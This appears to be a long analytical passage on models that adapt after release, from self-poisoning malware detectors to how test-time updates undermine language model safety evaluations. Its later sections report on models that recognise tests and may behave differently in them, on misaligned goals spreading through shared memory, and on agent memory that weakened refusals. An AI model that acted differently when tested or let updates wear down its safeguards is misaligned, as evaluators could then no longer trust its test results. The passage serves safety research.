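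Roh and colleagues also varied the share of hidden features. With nothing hidden, the model did not learn a useful description, probably because it could copy its input. The adapted model beat the frozen one at every share from 10% to 90%, and did best, with accuracy above 92%, when between 10% and 60% of features were hidden. Gandelsman and colleagues hid 75% of each photograph. An app's features may be harder to infer from one another than neighbouring patches of an image, so fewer can be hidden before the model has to guess.

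The balance between benign and malicious apps also mattered. When nine-tenths of the apps are benign, an encoder can achieve a low reconstruction loss by learning mainly about benign apps. Even with unbalanced data, MADCAT beat the frozen model on average. Balancing the original training data gave steadier results over time than balancing the data used for updates, and it is practical because developers already have labels for the original training data.

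Balancing the update data is harder in practice because an operator would not yet have labels for the new apps. In the main experiment, the researchers used the true labels of each month's apps to choose which ones the encoder would train on, although the loss itself did not use labels.

A second version avoids this. The ordinary detector assigns pseudo-labels to the month's apps, and the software picks equal numbers from the two groups, either at random, by highest confidence, or evenly across ten confidence levels. All three beat the frozen model and scored slightly lower than the version with true labels. The second version is the fairer guide to what a company could expect. Its encoder still trains only on reconstruction, so a wrong pseudo-label affects which apps it trains on but doesn't directly train it to give a wrong answer, as it could in a detector that trains on its own pseudo-labels.

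MADCAT was consistently more accurate than the frozen model on benign apps, but on malicious apps it was about as accurate and sometimes slightly worse. The improvement in F1 therefore came mainly from fewer false alarms, whereas the *LAMDA* results suggest that the main damage from drift is missed malware. Roh and colleagues do not explain why the results differ between benign and malicious apps.

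An invented example shows how F1 can rise this way. Suppose a month contains 900 benign and 100 malicious apps. The frozen detector catches 75 of the malicious apps and wrongly flags 45 benign ones, so its F1 is 0.68. After an update, it catches 74 and wrongly flags 18, so its F1 is 0.77. Users get far fewer needless warnings, but one more malicious app gets through, and whether the update is an improvement depends on what that app does.

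Several features of the experiment limit what it can prove:

- **The test mix.** Roh and colleagues do not make clear whether the apps they used for scoring kept the natural ratio of nine to one. If they balanced these too, the F1 scores are higher than they would be in use, for the reason Pendlebury and colleagues give. If they did not, an accuracy of 92% is less impressive than it sounds, since a program that called every app benign would reach about 90%.
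- **The timing within a month.** The encoder trained on some of a month's apps and was scored on others from the same month. A real detector must judge an app on the 2nd without having seen what arrives on the 20th.
- **The sample size.** In 2017, the data contained only about 205 malicious apps a month. With 30% held back, about 62 remained for scoring, so a single app could change the month's recall by 1.6 percentage points.
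- **The dataset.** All the results come from one platform and one set of features.

The last of these may be the most serious, because APIGraph seems to be an easy test. In the *CITADEL* experiments, an earlier active-learning method called Chen-AL scored an F1 of 92.4% on APIGraph, 43% on the twelve-year LAMDA collection and 30% on another twelve-year dataset. Chen-AL scored poorly on the longer datasets even though it receives new labels as it runs, so there is little reason to assume that a method without labels would do better.

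The most basic difficulty is that a company running MADCAT would know the reconstruction loss after every update but not whether the detector had become better at finding malware. Roh and colleagues could show that the updates worked because the apps were years old and their labels had long since settled. If reliable labels take a year, the company would find out next January whether this January's updates had helped, and by then it would have made eleven more months of updates.

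It could pay analysts to label a small random sample sooner. Twenty working days at 80 apps a day gives 1,600 labels, of which about 160 would be malware. If the detector caught 70% of those, the estimated detection rate would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points, which is precise enough to reveal a collapse but not a slow decline. Those labels could also go into retraining, which again raises the question of how much the label-free step adds.

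### Later work on adaptation without labels

Roh and colleagues called for tests on other kinds of malware, including Windows programs. Li and Bertino's LFreeDA adapts a Windows detector without new labels. It turns each program's bytes into a small greyscale image and describes the image in two parts, one for features that old and new programs share and one for features specific to a period. Together, the two parts must contain enough information to rebuild the image. A classifier trained on the shared part then assigns pseudo-labels to the new programs.

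The system discards pseudo-labels that look unreliable, keeping more than 55% of the programs, and trains a separate detector on the rest. This detector uses a map of the possible paths through a program's code, which carries more information than the image. The system is meant to learn from one month's programs and then classify the next month's, which is closer to real deployment than splitting the programs within a single month, as MADCAT does.

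LFreeDA improved accuracy by up to 12.6% and F1 by up to 11.1% over detectors that did not adapt. It came within 4% of the accuracy of a version trained with all the true labels, and it matched an earlier method that was given labels for 300 of the new programs. This is a good result without new labels, although labelling 300 programs takes less than four days at 80 a day. On another dataset, where some classes had very few samples, LFreeDA did not match the method with labels. Li and Bertino found that it works best with at least 244 samples of each class, which is a problem for a malware family that has only just appeared.

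*Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection* (Mousavipour, Dimanchev and Ghaderi, 2025) applies similar ideas to a detector that looks for signs of intrusion in network traffic. The detector updates while it runs, using pseudo-labels and a technique that limits forgetting. On three long-term datasets, its F1 score was up to 11.72% better than that of methods that relied on manual labels. If this result holds more widely, adapting without labels can work better than adapting with manual ones.

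Unlabelled data can also help when a model isn't updated after release. *Robust Semi-Supervised Temporal Intrusion Detection for Adversarial Cloud Networks* (2026) describes a detector trained on traffic of which only 10% had labels. When tested on two other datasets without further tuning, it generalised better than models trained only on labelled data. *Self-Supervised Learning for Android Malware Detection on a Time-Stamped Dataset* (2026) likewise uses unlabelled apps to learn features that survive attempts to disguise the code. A developer who trains this way and then freezes the model can test the exact weights that customers will use. The model's accuracy will still fall as malware changes, but perhaps more slowly than if it had learned only from labelled data.

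### When the adapting model is a safety tool

The argument for accepting untested weights is stronger for a malware detector such as MADCAT than for a general-purpose language model. A frozen detector gradually misses more malware, so freezing and updating both carry safety risks. For a language model, the main drawback of freezing is that its knowledge becomes dated, while an update could weaken its refusals or add a dangerous ability.

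A detector is also much easier to judge than a language model. It has one task with two possible answers, and for most apps the right answer eventually becomes known. An update that makes it better at that task also improves its contribution to safety. A language model has thousands of uses, and its safeguards are separate from most of them. Better predictions about new text therefore don't show that the model still refuses to write malware, just as fewer false alarms don't show that MADCAT catches more malware.

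A language model's overall score can likewise hide a decline in the behaviour that matters most. Roh and colleagues scored malicious and benign apps separately, and only this let them see that accuracy on malicious apps had sometimes fallen. An operator who followed F1 alone would have seen an improvement. The equivalent for a language model would be to measure refusals separately from general usefulness after an update, on requests like those it now receives.

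MADCAT takes a gradient step on every app selected for updates, including any written by malware authors, who could design their apps to shift the encoder in their favour. Roh and colleagues did not test this. A language model that trains on its users' messages would be similarly exposed, and attackers would have more freedom because a message can contain any text, while an app still has to run.

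The separate filters that companies put around their language models resemble malware detectors more closely than the models do. Like a detector, a filter sorts inputs into two groups, and people trying to get past it keep changing their wording. Over time, a filter with frozen weights would probably miss more of the requests it should block. If it updated itself on unlabelled requests, its operator would need fresh labels to find out whether it was still blocking the right ones.

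## Errors that build up when a model learns from its own predictions

Many methods train on pseudo-labels, which are the model's own predictions treated as correct labels. When a prediction is wrong, training on it makes the model more confident in the mistake, and that misplaced confidence carries over into its labels for the next batch of data. Malware researchers call this self-poisoning. MADCAT's encoder instead trains on features read directly from the app, so its training targets are always correct.

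### Three rounds of a wrong guess

A hypothetical malware detector adds up the weights of an app's features and converts the sum, z, into a probability that the app is malware, 1/(1 + e^−z). A new malware family hides its code with a packing tool that the detector has rarely seen. The tool's weight is −0.4, so an app with no other notable feature gets a probability of 40%. The detector labels the app harmless and trains on that label. With a learning rate of 1, the gradient step lowers the tool's weight by the predicted probability, 0.4, from −0.4 to −0.8.

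A second app from the same family also sends messages to premium-rate numbers, a feature with a weight of +1. Its sum is 0.6, so the original detector flags it with a probability of 65%. The table shows how the detector rates both apps as it trains on one app of the first kind per round.

| | First app: probability of malware | Second app: probability of malware |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before any update | 40% | 65% |
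| After round 1 | 31% | 55% |
| After round 2 | 25% | 47% |
| After round 3 | 20% | 41% |

After two rounds, the detector misses an app that it would have caught at release, although the malware hasn't changed. If it then trains on the second app, the weight for premium-rate messages also falls, and the detector may start to miss malware that never used the packing tool.

A common precaution is to discard predictions below a confidence threshold. A threshold of 95% would have stopped the errors in this example at the start, because the detector was only 60% sure that the first app was harmless. But a threshold does not help when a model is confident and wrong. *MORPH* (Alam, Fieblinger and colleagues, 2024) compared the confidence of correct and incorrect predictions by neural networks on Android and Windows programs. Correct predictions generally had higher confidence, but some incorrect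 ones had high confidence too.

### DroidEvolver and the discovery of self-poisoning

DroidEvolver was an early attempt to keep an Android malware detector up to date without new labels. It combines five linear models in a weighted vote. When one model starts to disagree with the others, the system treats it as out of date and retrains it, using the result of the vote as the label.

For the original results in *DroidEvolver*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2019) trained the system on 6,286 apps from 2011 and tested it on 57,539 apps from the next five years. They reported an F1 score of 95.27%, which declined by only 1.06% a year on average. However, about half of the apps in their dataset were malicious, compared with roughly a tenth in real use, a kind of unrealistic mix that Pendlebury and colleagues call spatial bias.

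An unrealistic mix of malicious and harmless apps raises the F1 score, as the previous section explained, and makes pseudo-labels look more reliable than they would be in use. Suppose a detector catches 95% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of harmless apps. Among 500 malicious and 500 harmless apps, it labels 500 as malware, and 25 of those labels (5%) are wrong. Among 100 malicious and 900 harmless apps, it labels 140 as malware, and 45 of those labels (32%) are wrong. If the detector then trains on its own labels, almost a third of its malware examples in the second case are harmless apps.

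Kan, Pendlebury and colleagues (2021) re-examined DroidEvolver in *Investigating Labelless Drift Adaptation for Malware Detection* after correcting such biases. Alam and colleagues recount in *ADAPT* that DroidEvolver's performance dropped suddenly and severely because the system was reinforcing its own errors. Kan and colleagues' improved version, DroidEvolver++, also deteriorated quickly when it had only pseudo-labels to learn from.

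The MORPH experiments show the effect of the updates most directly, because they test DroidEvolver++ with and without them. On Android apps from 2020 and 2021, updating the detector lowered its F1 score by 2.65%, so freezing it would have given better detection with less work.

MORPH, a neural network that retrains every month, averaged an F1 score of 53.8% on the same data, against 23.3% for DroidEvolver++. Most of that gap comes from the type of model, since MORPH's updates improved on a frozen version of its network by only about 4%. The updates did reduce missed malware. Alam and colleagues attribute part of MORPH's greater stability to keeping the original labelled data. Half of each training batch has true labels, which counteract errors in the pseudo-labels. MORPH still showed slight self-poisoning towards the end of the test.

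The researchers also explain why no method of this kind can work for every new threat. If the model labels every sample of a new malware family as harmless, more training on its own labels won't give it a correct example of that family, so a person has to label some samples. In one test, having people label 100 apps every other month and using MORPH in the months between gave results comparable to labelling 100 apps every month.

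### How ADAPT and LFreeDA try to break the loop

ADAPT, published in July 2025, sets separate confidence thresholds for accepting a model's "harmless" and "malware" labels. People who write malware try to make it look harmless, so ADAPT accepts the "harmless" label only when the model is very sure. Programmers of ordinary apps have no reason to imitate malware, so a less confident prediction of malware can still be useful. On one Android dataset, the best starting thresholds were 96–98% for harmless apps and 63–70% for malware, depending on the model.

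The thresholds then move with the data:

new threshold = λ × average confidence this month + (1 − λ) × starting threshold

Here λ is a number between 0 and 0.5. If the starting threshold for malware is 70%, the average confidence is 60% and λ is 0.3, the new threshold is 67%. This lets in samples of unfamiliar malware that a fixed threshold would exclude, but it also lowers the threshold just when the model's confidence has fallen.

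Each month, ADAPT trains on the original labelled data and the new pseudo-labelled apps. It also trains on altered copies of apps, and on blends of pairs of apps and their labels (mixup), which makes the model's confidence a better guide to whether it is right. It doesn't keep pseudo-labels from earlier months, so an old mistake persists only through the model that assigns the new labels.

Alam and colleagues tested ADAPT with three types of model on five datasets. The table gives average F1 scores (out of 100) for XGBoost, a widely used decision-tree method. DroidEvolver++ is a different type of model, so its column shows how the older system performed on the same data, not the effect of updating.

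| Test data | Frozen XGBoost | XGBoost with ADAPT | XGBoost retrained on true labels | DroidEvolver++ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Android, 2020–21 | 44.9 | 57.1 | 68.3 | 34.7 |
| Android, 2013–18 | 66.5 | 73.2 | 85.5 | 42.3 |
| Windows, 2020 | 99.2 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 90.8 |
| Windows, 2018 | 92.3 | 93.5 | 93.1 | 76.9 |
| PDF files, 2012 | 97.9 | 98.6 | 99.2 | 60.8 |

ADAPT beat the frozen model in every row. Where the drift was strong, it closed roughly a third to a half of the gap between the frozen model and one given true labels. Unlike MADCAT, it also caught more malware. On the 2013–18 apps, the share of malware that XGBoost missed fell from 42.7% to 22.2%, while false alarms rose from about 1% to 2.3% of harmless apps.

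ADAPT still built up errors by learning from its own predictions, though. On those apps, the share of harmless apps it wrongly labelled as malware grew over time, especially after four years. Insomnia, an older self-training method, stayed fairly stable on the same data for two years and then declined sharply.

LFreeDA (November 2025) trains a new labelling model from scratch every month on the original labelled programs and the latest unlabelled ones, so the August model doesn't inherit the July model's errors. Li and Bertino chose this design specifically to avoid self-poisoning.

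Errors within a month remain, so LFreeDA filters its pseudo-labels. It discards predictions with less than 95% confidence. To catch confident mistakes, it also discards programs whose internal representation is unusual for the class the model assigned them. Together, the filters raised the accuracy of the pseudo-labels from 79.8% to 88.2% and kept 61% of the programs. The final detector averaged 82% accuracy over five monthly updates.

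About one in eight of the remaining labels was still wrong, and such errors may cluster in a few classes. When Li and Bertino used the method to sort programs into seven malware families and a harmless class, with little data for some of them, accuracy was 52.9%. The model's early mistakes on a family carried through to that family's filtered labels. Li and Bertino point out that nobody can directly check how well the filter works in deployment without true labels, so an operator would have trouble noticing this problem.

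Training from scratch stops errors from passing from model to model, but errors can still grow as the labelled data gets older. The labelled programs date from March to May 2024, and new programs are likely to resemble them less each month. Five updates are too few to show how quickly errors grow for this reason.

### Entropy minimisation and collapse in image models

Research on image classification has tested much longer series of updates. Its best-known method, TENT, which Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues introduced in 2020, minimises the entropy of the model's predictions. Entropy measures how evenly a prediction is spread over the possible answers:

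H = −Σ p log p

If a model gives a picture a 60% chance of showing a cat and a 40% chance of showing a dog, its prediction has an entropy of 0.67, using natural logarithms. At 90% and 10% the entropy is 0.33, and at 100% and 0% it is zero. TENT takes gradient steps that lower the entropy of the model's predictions on each incoming batch of images. It changes only the weights that scale and shift signals in the network's normalisation layers, which are less than 1% of the total.

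Training with this formula makes the model's favoured answer more probable, whether or not it is right. The effect is similar to training on pseudo-labels, although the formula contains none. It often helps on damaged photographs that the model can still mostly classify correctly, and TENT improved accuracy on standard tests of that kind.

A useless model can achieve a perfect score on this objective. If it calls every picture a cat with complete certainty, its entropy is zero, and further training on this objective won't correct it. This is an example of collapse, in which a model gives the same few answers whatever the input. Updating only a small share of the weights can still cause collapse, because those weights affect how the network processes every image.

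Short tests can miss collapse, so *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark of 7.5 million corrupted images in which the corruption changes gradually. All but one of the leading methods tested eventually did worse than a model that never adapted. The failures included methods designed to prevent collapse.

The researchers compared the more elaborate methods with a deliberately simple one, also called RDumb, which adapts in the usual way but returns to the original weights every 1,000 steps. RDumb matched or beat the other methods on every benchmark in the study. Resetting discards useful adaptation along with accumulated errors, so its success suggests that the models could quickly relearn what they needed and that much of what they learned over longer periods was harmful.

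Later work has explained some of this. In *The Entropy Enigma* (2024), Press and colleagues found that entropy minimisation at first makes a network represent new images much like its training images, which raises accuracy. After many more steps, it pushes the representations away from those of the training images, and accuracy falls. In *Persistent Test-Time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (2024), Hoang and colleagues repeatedly exposed adapting models to the same conditions and found that performance could still decline from one pass to the next, so a model can deteriorate without encountering new conditions. Hoang and colleagues' method monitors for signs of divergence and adjusts the updates, which is one use for the alarms discussed later.

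### Why the settings are hard to choose

The learning rate largely determines how quickly a model learns anything useful from new data and how quickly it goes wrong. In the packing tool example, the detector misses the second app after two rounds at a rate of 1, and after 19 rounds at a rate of 0.1. The slower detector would pass a ten-round test and later fail in the same way.

Developers usually choose a learning rate by testing which gives the best accuracy on labelled data. An operator with only unlabelled data can't measure accuracy, and the training loss is a poor substitute. With entropy minimisation, a rate high enough to make the model collapse could also give the lowest loss.

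Research papers often avoid the difficulty by using labels that an operator would not have. For each method and dataset, Alam and colleagues tried 200 random combinations of settings and generally chose the one that performed best on a labelled validation set. For the Android datasets, this set covered the six months after the training data. A developer could do the same before release, but the choice would reflect those six months and not later drift.

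Without this step, a model that learns from pseudo-labels can do worse than a frozen one. For their dataset of 2018 Windows programs, they had no separate validation data and reused the settings from the 2020 dataset. XGBoost with ADAPT still improved slightly on the frozen model. But Adaptive Random Forest, an older method they had modified to learn from pseudo-labels, flagged 91.8% of harmless programs as malware. Its F1 score was 69.7, compared with 86.3 for an ordinary frozen random forest.

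The detector had failed badly despite that score of 69.7. About 53% of the test programs were malicious, so a detector that labelled every program as malware would have scored about 69. On the PDF files, for which the researchers did tune the settings, the same method made the opposite error, missing 80% of malware.

Zhao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about image models in *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023). They found it very hard to choose good settings, partly because each update depends on the batches that came before it. Settings that work on one stream of images may therefore fail when the same images arrive in a different order.

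### Does masked reconstruction avoid the problem?

Masked reconstruction and predicting a user's next word avoid this particular loop because the correct answer is already in the input. If the model classifies an app as harmless, training doesn't reinforce that classification because it isn't part of the loss.

A model trained this way can still drift. Suppose a detector's classification head flags an app when an internal number is above 5. Updates to the encoder may improve reconstruction while moving that number for a typical malicious app from 6 to 5.5 and then to 4.9. The head then misses the app, even though every training target was correct. The reconstruction loss doesn't penalize this shift, so small changes can add up over thousands of steps.

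This drift differs in that missing one app doesn't make the model more likely to miss the next. Sun and colleagues' rotation task also has correct targets, and its lasting gains are encouraging. But each of their long image streams had one constant type of damage, whereas malware keeps changing.

Some systems mix the two kinds of training. When Tandon and colleagues' long-text model trains on its own words, its earlier output serves as the correct answer, including any false statements. A language model that trains only on user messages avoids this, unless users paste in text it wrote earlier.

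### Update 10, update 1,000 and update 100,000

A test at release measures how accurate the model is before the first update. For self-training, there is a theorem about how far that accuracy can carry forward. Alam and colleagues build on it to justify ADAPT. It assumes that the data changes only a little between updates and that the proportions of malicious and harmless programs stay the same. Leaving out a term for the limited number of samples, it says:

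loss after T updates ≤ β^(T+1) × original loss, where β is at least 2

If the original loss is 1%, the limit is at least 64% after five updates and 128% after six. The loss in the theorem can't exceed 100%, so by the sixth update the original test result no longer places any limit on the error, even under favourable assumptions. The error doesn't necessarily double with each update, and ADAPT remained useful for dozens of monthly updates.

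So by update 10, a developer needs evidence about the updates themselves. The number of updates alone is a poor measure of how much the model has changed, because each monthly update in ADAPT retrains a whole model on thousands of apps, while each update in TENT is a single small step.

Longer experiments show that even a good result after many updates may not last. Alam and colleagues tested a version of ADAPT that learned only from pseudo-labels, without the original labelled data. On Android apps from 2013 onwards, it was 0.8% better than the frozen model over the first 18 months. Over longer periods, its average F1 score fell to 61.2, below the frozen model's average of 66.5 over the full five and a half years.

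The image experiments are the best available guide to how a model that continually updates on its own predictions will perform after 100,000 updates. The *RDumb* benchmark has 7.5 million images, which is about 117,000 updates at 64 images per update, and by the end most methods performed worse than the frozen model. A good result at release, or even after 1,000 updates, is therefore weak evidence that such a model will still be better than a frozen one after 100,000.

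If the system returns to its original weights every 1,000 updates, it is never more than 1,000 updates away from the weights that the evaluators examined, even after 100,000 updates. A developer can therefore test the longest run between resets with a trial of 1,000 updates, although the trial can't cover all the data that might arrive during such a run.

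## Why a test result is taken to hold after release

Suppose a language model refuses 99% of requests for malware in a pre-deployment evaluation. The developer releases it and expects it to refuse about 99% of such requests from users. This expectation depends on four assumptions:

1. The test measured the right property, in this case the model's tendency to refuse requests for malware.
2. The weights in use are the ones that the evaluators tested.
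3. Users' requests resemble the requests in the test.
4. The model doesn't behave differently during a test.

Test-time training breaks the assumption about weights at the first update. The other three assumptions can fail even when a model is frozen, so a fair comparison has to start with how well the argument holds for frozen models.

### Does the test measure the right property?

Developers often measure safety with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring method. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Two benchmarks that measure the same property should rank the models in a similar order. Benchmarks of abilities such as reasoning generally did, but refusal benchmarks often agreed only weakly, and some pairs didn't agree at all. Sharing a scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks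 better than testing the same concept did.

An update that improved only a model's reasoning could make the model look less biased on BBQ, a widely reported test of social bias. One BBQ question mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym and asks who is strong. The text doesn't say, so the correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons carelessly. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with their results on reasoning tests than with their results on other tests of bias.

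*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks by 29 experts, found weaknesses in what the benchmarks measured, the tasks they used and how they scored answers. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey that discusses the review, only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

Weak agreement between two benchmarks doesn't prove that either is bad. Desai and colleagues point out that safety concepts may have several dimensions, so one refusal benchmark might be mostly about weapons and another about harassment. A developer can also make a narrower claim, such as "the model refused 495 of these 500 requests for malware", which is much easier to defend than "the model is safe" and easier to check again after an update.

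### Are the tested weights the ones in use?

If a model is frozen, anyone with access to the weights can check whether the released model is the one that was tested by comparing two files. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes how a government institute relies on this match. The institute receives a model, tests it and reports on it, and the developer then releases the same model. After an update, the report refers to weights that are no longer in use, which is why *In-Cell Learning* describes the main drawback of continual learning after release as "loss of certification". In a talk at the ICML conference, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan says that many evaluation and alignment techniques assume a single, static model.

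With test-time training, the deployed model no longer has the weights that were tested. Its behaviour could still be the same, since an update that moves every weight by a tiny amount may leave all 495 refusals in place. But a test of the original weights provides no direct evidence of what the update does. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes one way refusals could be lost. If an update changes how a model categorises things, a request that used to count as harmful may no longer trigger a refusal.

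### Do users' requests resemble the test?

This assumption can fail badly even when the weights stay the same, as it has for malware detectors. A language model might also behave dangerously only in circumstances that the tests leave out. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* suggests that a model might consider drastic strategies only once it is clearly deployed in the real world and has access to much more computing power.

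Rare behaviour is hard to find in any case. If a model misbehaves in one session in 100,000, a test of 4,100 sessions has about a 4% chance of including at least one case. A million sessions with users would include about ten cases.

Testers, however, deliberately choose requests that are likely to make the model fail, so a good result on a hard test should carry over to the easier requests that most users send. This argument is strong for the kinds of difficulty that the testers thought of, but it gives little assurance about a jailbreak (a wording that gets round a model's refusals) invented after the test.

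### Does the model behave differently during a test?

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) calls it a "silent assumption" of safety benchmarks that a model's behaviour in tests is a good guide to its behaviour in use. Models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. The models' AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of real use, was between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5. The newest model from each of the three large companies scored higher than its predecessors.

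A model that recognises a test can behave differently, but does not necessarily do so, and Li and colleagues did not measure whether the models acted on that recognition. Other evidence is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues found in 2026 that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested. Abdelnabi and Salem, however, found that manipulating models' awareness of being tested changed their safety-related behaviour. The size and direction of the change depended on the model, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026).

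*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that at least one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment. The model often said that it was being tested, so the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

Evaluators can partly correct for a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained such a model, then adjusted its internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. This method requires access to the model's internals, and evaluators might have to repeat the work as updates change them. The Oxford group also suggests that a model might learn to recognise tests after release and become more cautious in them, so this assumption could hold at first and fail later.

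### Separating new inputs from new weights

When an adapting model gets better or worse after release, the cause may be its inputs, its weights or both. The total change can be split into two parts using the model's risk, which in statistics means its expected loss on a given kind of data:

effect of new inputs = risk of original weights on new inputs − risk of original weights on test inputs

effect of new weights = risk of updated weights on new inputs − risk of original weights on new inputs

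The two add up to the total change since the test. A frozen model has only the first.

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) further breaks down the effect of new inputs by cause. In one example, a model that predicts employment is trained on data from West Virginia and used in Maryland. It may do worse there because Maryland has more people from groups whose employment it already predicted poorly. If so, retraining it on data reweighted to resemble Maryland's population may help.

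The effect of new weights can have opposite signs for usefulness and safety. The table gives invented figures for a customer service assistant.

| | Original weights, test inputs | Original weights, new inputs | Updated weights, new inputs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary questions answered wrongly | 10% | 18% | 12% |
| Harmful requests answered | 1% | 2% | 5% |

Wrong answers rose by 8 percentage points because customers started asking about new products, and the updates then reduced them by 6 points. Harmful answers rose by 1 point because people found new ways of asking, and by another 3 because of the updates.

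An overall error count would hide this. Suppose the assistant receives 9,900 ordinary questions and 100 harmful requests in a month. With its original weights, it would give 1,782 wrong answers and 2 harmful ones, a total of 1,784 errors. With the updated weights, it would give 1,188 wrong answers and 5 harmful ones, a total of 1,193. Total errors would fall by a third while harmful answers more than doubled. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics research, likewise warns that better task performance after an update does not establish safety.

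To measure the effect of the weight updates separately from the effect of new inputs, the operator has to keep a copy of the original weights, run it on the same inputs as the updated model, and have someone judge both sets of answers. Without the copy, the operator might see harmful answers rise from 1% to 5% but couldn't tell whether switching off the updates would help.

Rerunning the original test on the updated weights only measures how the model handles the original requests. *TRACE* (2026) analyses this kind of comparison, in which a model trained on new data is compared with its predecessor on the old data. This helps show what a model has forgotten, but it can miss failures on new requests. For example, the updated assistant might still answer only 1% of the harmful requests in the original test while answering 5% of the harmful requests people now send.

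### How one step can help the task and weaken a safeguard

The earlier two-weight example of how unlabelled steps can help also shows how they can do harm. The gradient of the main task was (1, 0), the self-supervised gradient was (0.6, 0.8) and the learning rate was 0.1, so the update moved the weights by (−0.06, −0.08) and lowered the main loss by about 0.06.

Suppose the model also has a safety loss, which is high when it answers requests it should refuse, and the gradient of that loss is (0.5, −1). The same step changes the safety loss by about

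0.5 × (−0.06) + (−1) × (−0.08) = −0.03 + 0.08 = +0.05

The change in the first weight slightly strengthens the safeguard, but the change in the second weakens it by more. If the safety gradient were (0.5, 1), the same step would lower the safety loss by 0.11. The update formula contains only the self-supervised loss, so it does not determine whether the safety loss rises or falls.

In this example, the main task doesn't conflict with the safeguard, since a labelled step on the main task would have moved the weights by (−0.1, 0) and lowered the safety loss by 0.05. The self-supervised step also helps the main task, but it harms the safeguard. Sun and colleagues' condition, that the gradients of the main and self-supervised tasks point in similar directions, therefore does not protect a safeguard even when the condition is met.

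The harm from many steps depends on whether they keep changing the safety loss in the same direction. A hundred steps that each add 0.05 would raise the loss by 5. If each step were equally likely to add or subtract 0.05, a hundred steps would typically change it by only about 0.5. These figures are rough because the gradients change as the weights move. Only experiments on real models can show which case is more realistic.

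### Testing the update rule together with the weights

A developer can partly repair the argument by testing the original weights and the update rule as one system. How well this works depends on how long the updates last.

With resetting updates, the system starts from the original weights θ for every input. Its answer to an input x is

answer = f(x; θ − α∇L(θ; x))

where f is the calculation that turns an input and a set of weights into an answer. Only x differs from one input to the next. The whole system is therefore as fixed as a frozen model, although the weights that produce the answer are different each time. Evaluators can send it 500 requests for malware with updates switched on and count the refusals. If they switched the updates off, they would be testing a system that no user encounters. In the example above, they would miss the rise of 0.05 in the safety loss.

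The way a model updates can complicate testing. Sun and colleagues' method updates on randomly cropped copies of an image, so evaluators may need to run the same input several times. If a system updates on a batch of messages from several users, the answer one user gets depends on what the others sent. If a model updates as it reads a long document, evaluators need to test harmful requests both on their own and at the end of long texts.

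With session-persistent updates, evaluators have to test whole conversations. Test conversations and users' conversations all start from the original weights, but evaluators can cover only a tiny share of the possible conversations. Even if there were just 20 kinds of message, there would be about 10 trillion possible sequences of ten messages.

With continual updates, a model's current weights depend on everything users have sent it since release. If a hospital and a games company install the same tested model, they will have two different models a month later. Evaluators can run the update rule on a simulated month of messages and test the resulting model, ideally repeating this for several different simulated months. This gives better evidence than testing the original weights alone, but evaluators can't use the real messages before release because users haven't sent them yet. The next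 section explains an impossibility theorem that makes precise the limits of testing only the original weights.

If the test includes the update rule, the assumption about weights holds again in a sense, because the rule that changes them is part of the tested system. But the assumption about inputs becomes much harder to satisfy. Individual requests must resemble those in the simulation, and so must the months of messages that came before them and the order in which those messages arrived.

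Updating a model can also make the components around it less effective. For example, a filter that worked well on the original model's answers may work less well on the updated model's. For robots, *Physical AI* recommends release tests that run the updated control policy together with its monitor, filter and fallback.

Evaluators should run these tests on copies of the model and then discard the copies. If they test the live model while it is still learning, the test questions become part of its training data. The Oxford group warns that the model might then learn to pass evaluations instead of becoming safe.

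### How much frozen weights matter

The Oxford group takes the strictest view. It argues that an evaluation of a continually learning model has a half-life, because each interaction may shift what the model knows and does. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that guaranteeing a fixed function is safe for every input is already hard, and that it is much harder for a function that changes its own weights. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* adds that developers lose the advantage of applying their safety measures last, after all the other training.

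Others object that this makes frozen models sound safer than they are. *Position* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, argues that a fixed model either gets worse as the world changes or needs people to step in, and that both carry risks. Frozen malware detectors do get worse over time, which supports this argument, but it is less convincing for a language model's refusals, which don't obviously need new knowledge to keep working, except against new jailbreaks.

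A second objection is that a model's behaviour can change in use while its weights stay fixed. Redwood Research argues that a model with largely harmless motives at release could acquire dangerous ones through the text it reads. One copy might pursue a harmful goal on an unusual task and leave traces in a shared codebase or memory file that lead other copies to adopt the goal. As a mild precedent, Redwood cites a period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X. It considers a deliberate, consistent version of this quite unlikely for the models it discusses. But it criticises most companies for ignoring the possibility in their risk reports and treating a model's motives at release as a guide to its motives throughout deployment.

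Such changes can be large. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, gave a memory to a coding agent built on Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked on a set of software problems for three rounds and summarised the strategies it had used. The researchers then tested it on requests for harmful code, with those summaries in its input. It refused 54.4% of the requests, compared with 99.4% without the memory, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The weights were the same in both tests, and an evaluation of the model without its memory would have missed almost all of the problem.

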